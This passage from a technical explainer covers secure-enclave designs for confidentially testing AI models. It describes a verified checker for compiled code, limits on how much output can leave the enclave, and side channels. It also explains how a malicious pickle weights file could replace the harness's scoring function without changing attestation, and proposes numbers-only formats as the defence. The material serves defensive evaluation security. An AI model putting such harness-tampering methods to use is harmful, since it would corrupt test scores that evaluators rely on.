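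1. The code's owner compiles it with a modified compiler, which inserts a safety check before each risky instruction and lists every place that a computed jump may go.
2. The owner sends the result, encrypted, to an enclave that contains only the public checker.
3. The checker follows every path through the machine code. It confirms that each safety check is present and correct and that no jump can skip one.
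4. If the code passes, the checker fills in the real memory limits and starts the program.

As with /CONFIDENTIAL, nobody has to trust the compiler. The compiler does most of the processing, which keeps the checker small. Liu and colleagues wrote fewer than 2,000 lines for the trusted part, although it also depends on a disassembler and Intel's development kit. The whole file is 1.9 megabytes, compared with 26 megabytes for Z3, which a conventional proof-based design might need inside the enclave.

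The safety checks stop the program from writing outside the enclave, changing its own code, altering the checker's data or jumping to unapproved places. All output goes through a function that encrypts it, pads it to a fixed length and can limit the number and size of messages. For the test, the limit could be one message of ten bits, just enough for a score from 0 to 1,000. The full set of checks added 5 to 40 per cent to the running time on ten standard benchmarks, and 23 per cent on a small neural network.

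Deflection does not guarantee that the program computes the right thing, so a secret harness could still use its ten bits to send k₁. The parties would do better to make the harness public and keep only the engine secret. But the policies restrict only where code may write, so the checker would need another rule to stop the engine from reading the answer key.

Liu and colleagues only partly cover side channels. The program stops if the host interrupts it unusually often, which hinders attacks that depend on interruptions, but they leave attacks on the processor's shared last-level cache to future work. They argue for the policies' soundness by citing earlier research on similar rules, and give no machine-checked proof that their checker enforces the policies. The prototype handles single-threaded programs for ordinary processors, not GPU code.

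### Weights that contain code

The developer can also send code into the enclave inside the model files. PyTorch models are still often saved in Python's older pickle format, and loading a pickle file can run any Python function. Some models also come with Python files that define custom layers. The hardware's measurement at launch doesn't cover any of this code. A malicious weights file could therefore replace the harness's scoring function before the first question without changing the attestation report.

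The theorems for the test cover all w but assume that w consists of tables of numbers, so the loader has to ensure that it does. The loader should accept only a format that contains nothing but numbers and a description of their layout, such as safetensors, and reject any file that doesn't match the agreed shape. A proof of the loader should cover every possible sequence of bytes, because a mistake in handling a malformed file could let the developer overwrite memory.

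Marking data memory as non-executable is a sensible extra precaution against injected machine code. It does not stop injected Python code, because the interpreter reads a Python program as data and the processor runs only the interpreter.

Once the file is known to contain only numbers, the theorem covers even maliciously trained weights. Such weights can change which letters the model picks, and so change the score, but they cannot make the harness do anything else. A developer whose model needs a new kind of layer would have to submit the layer's code separately. The parties could then review the code and include it in the measured image, or let a public checker examine it inside the enclave.
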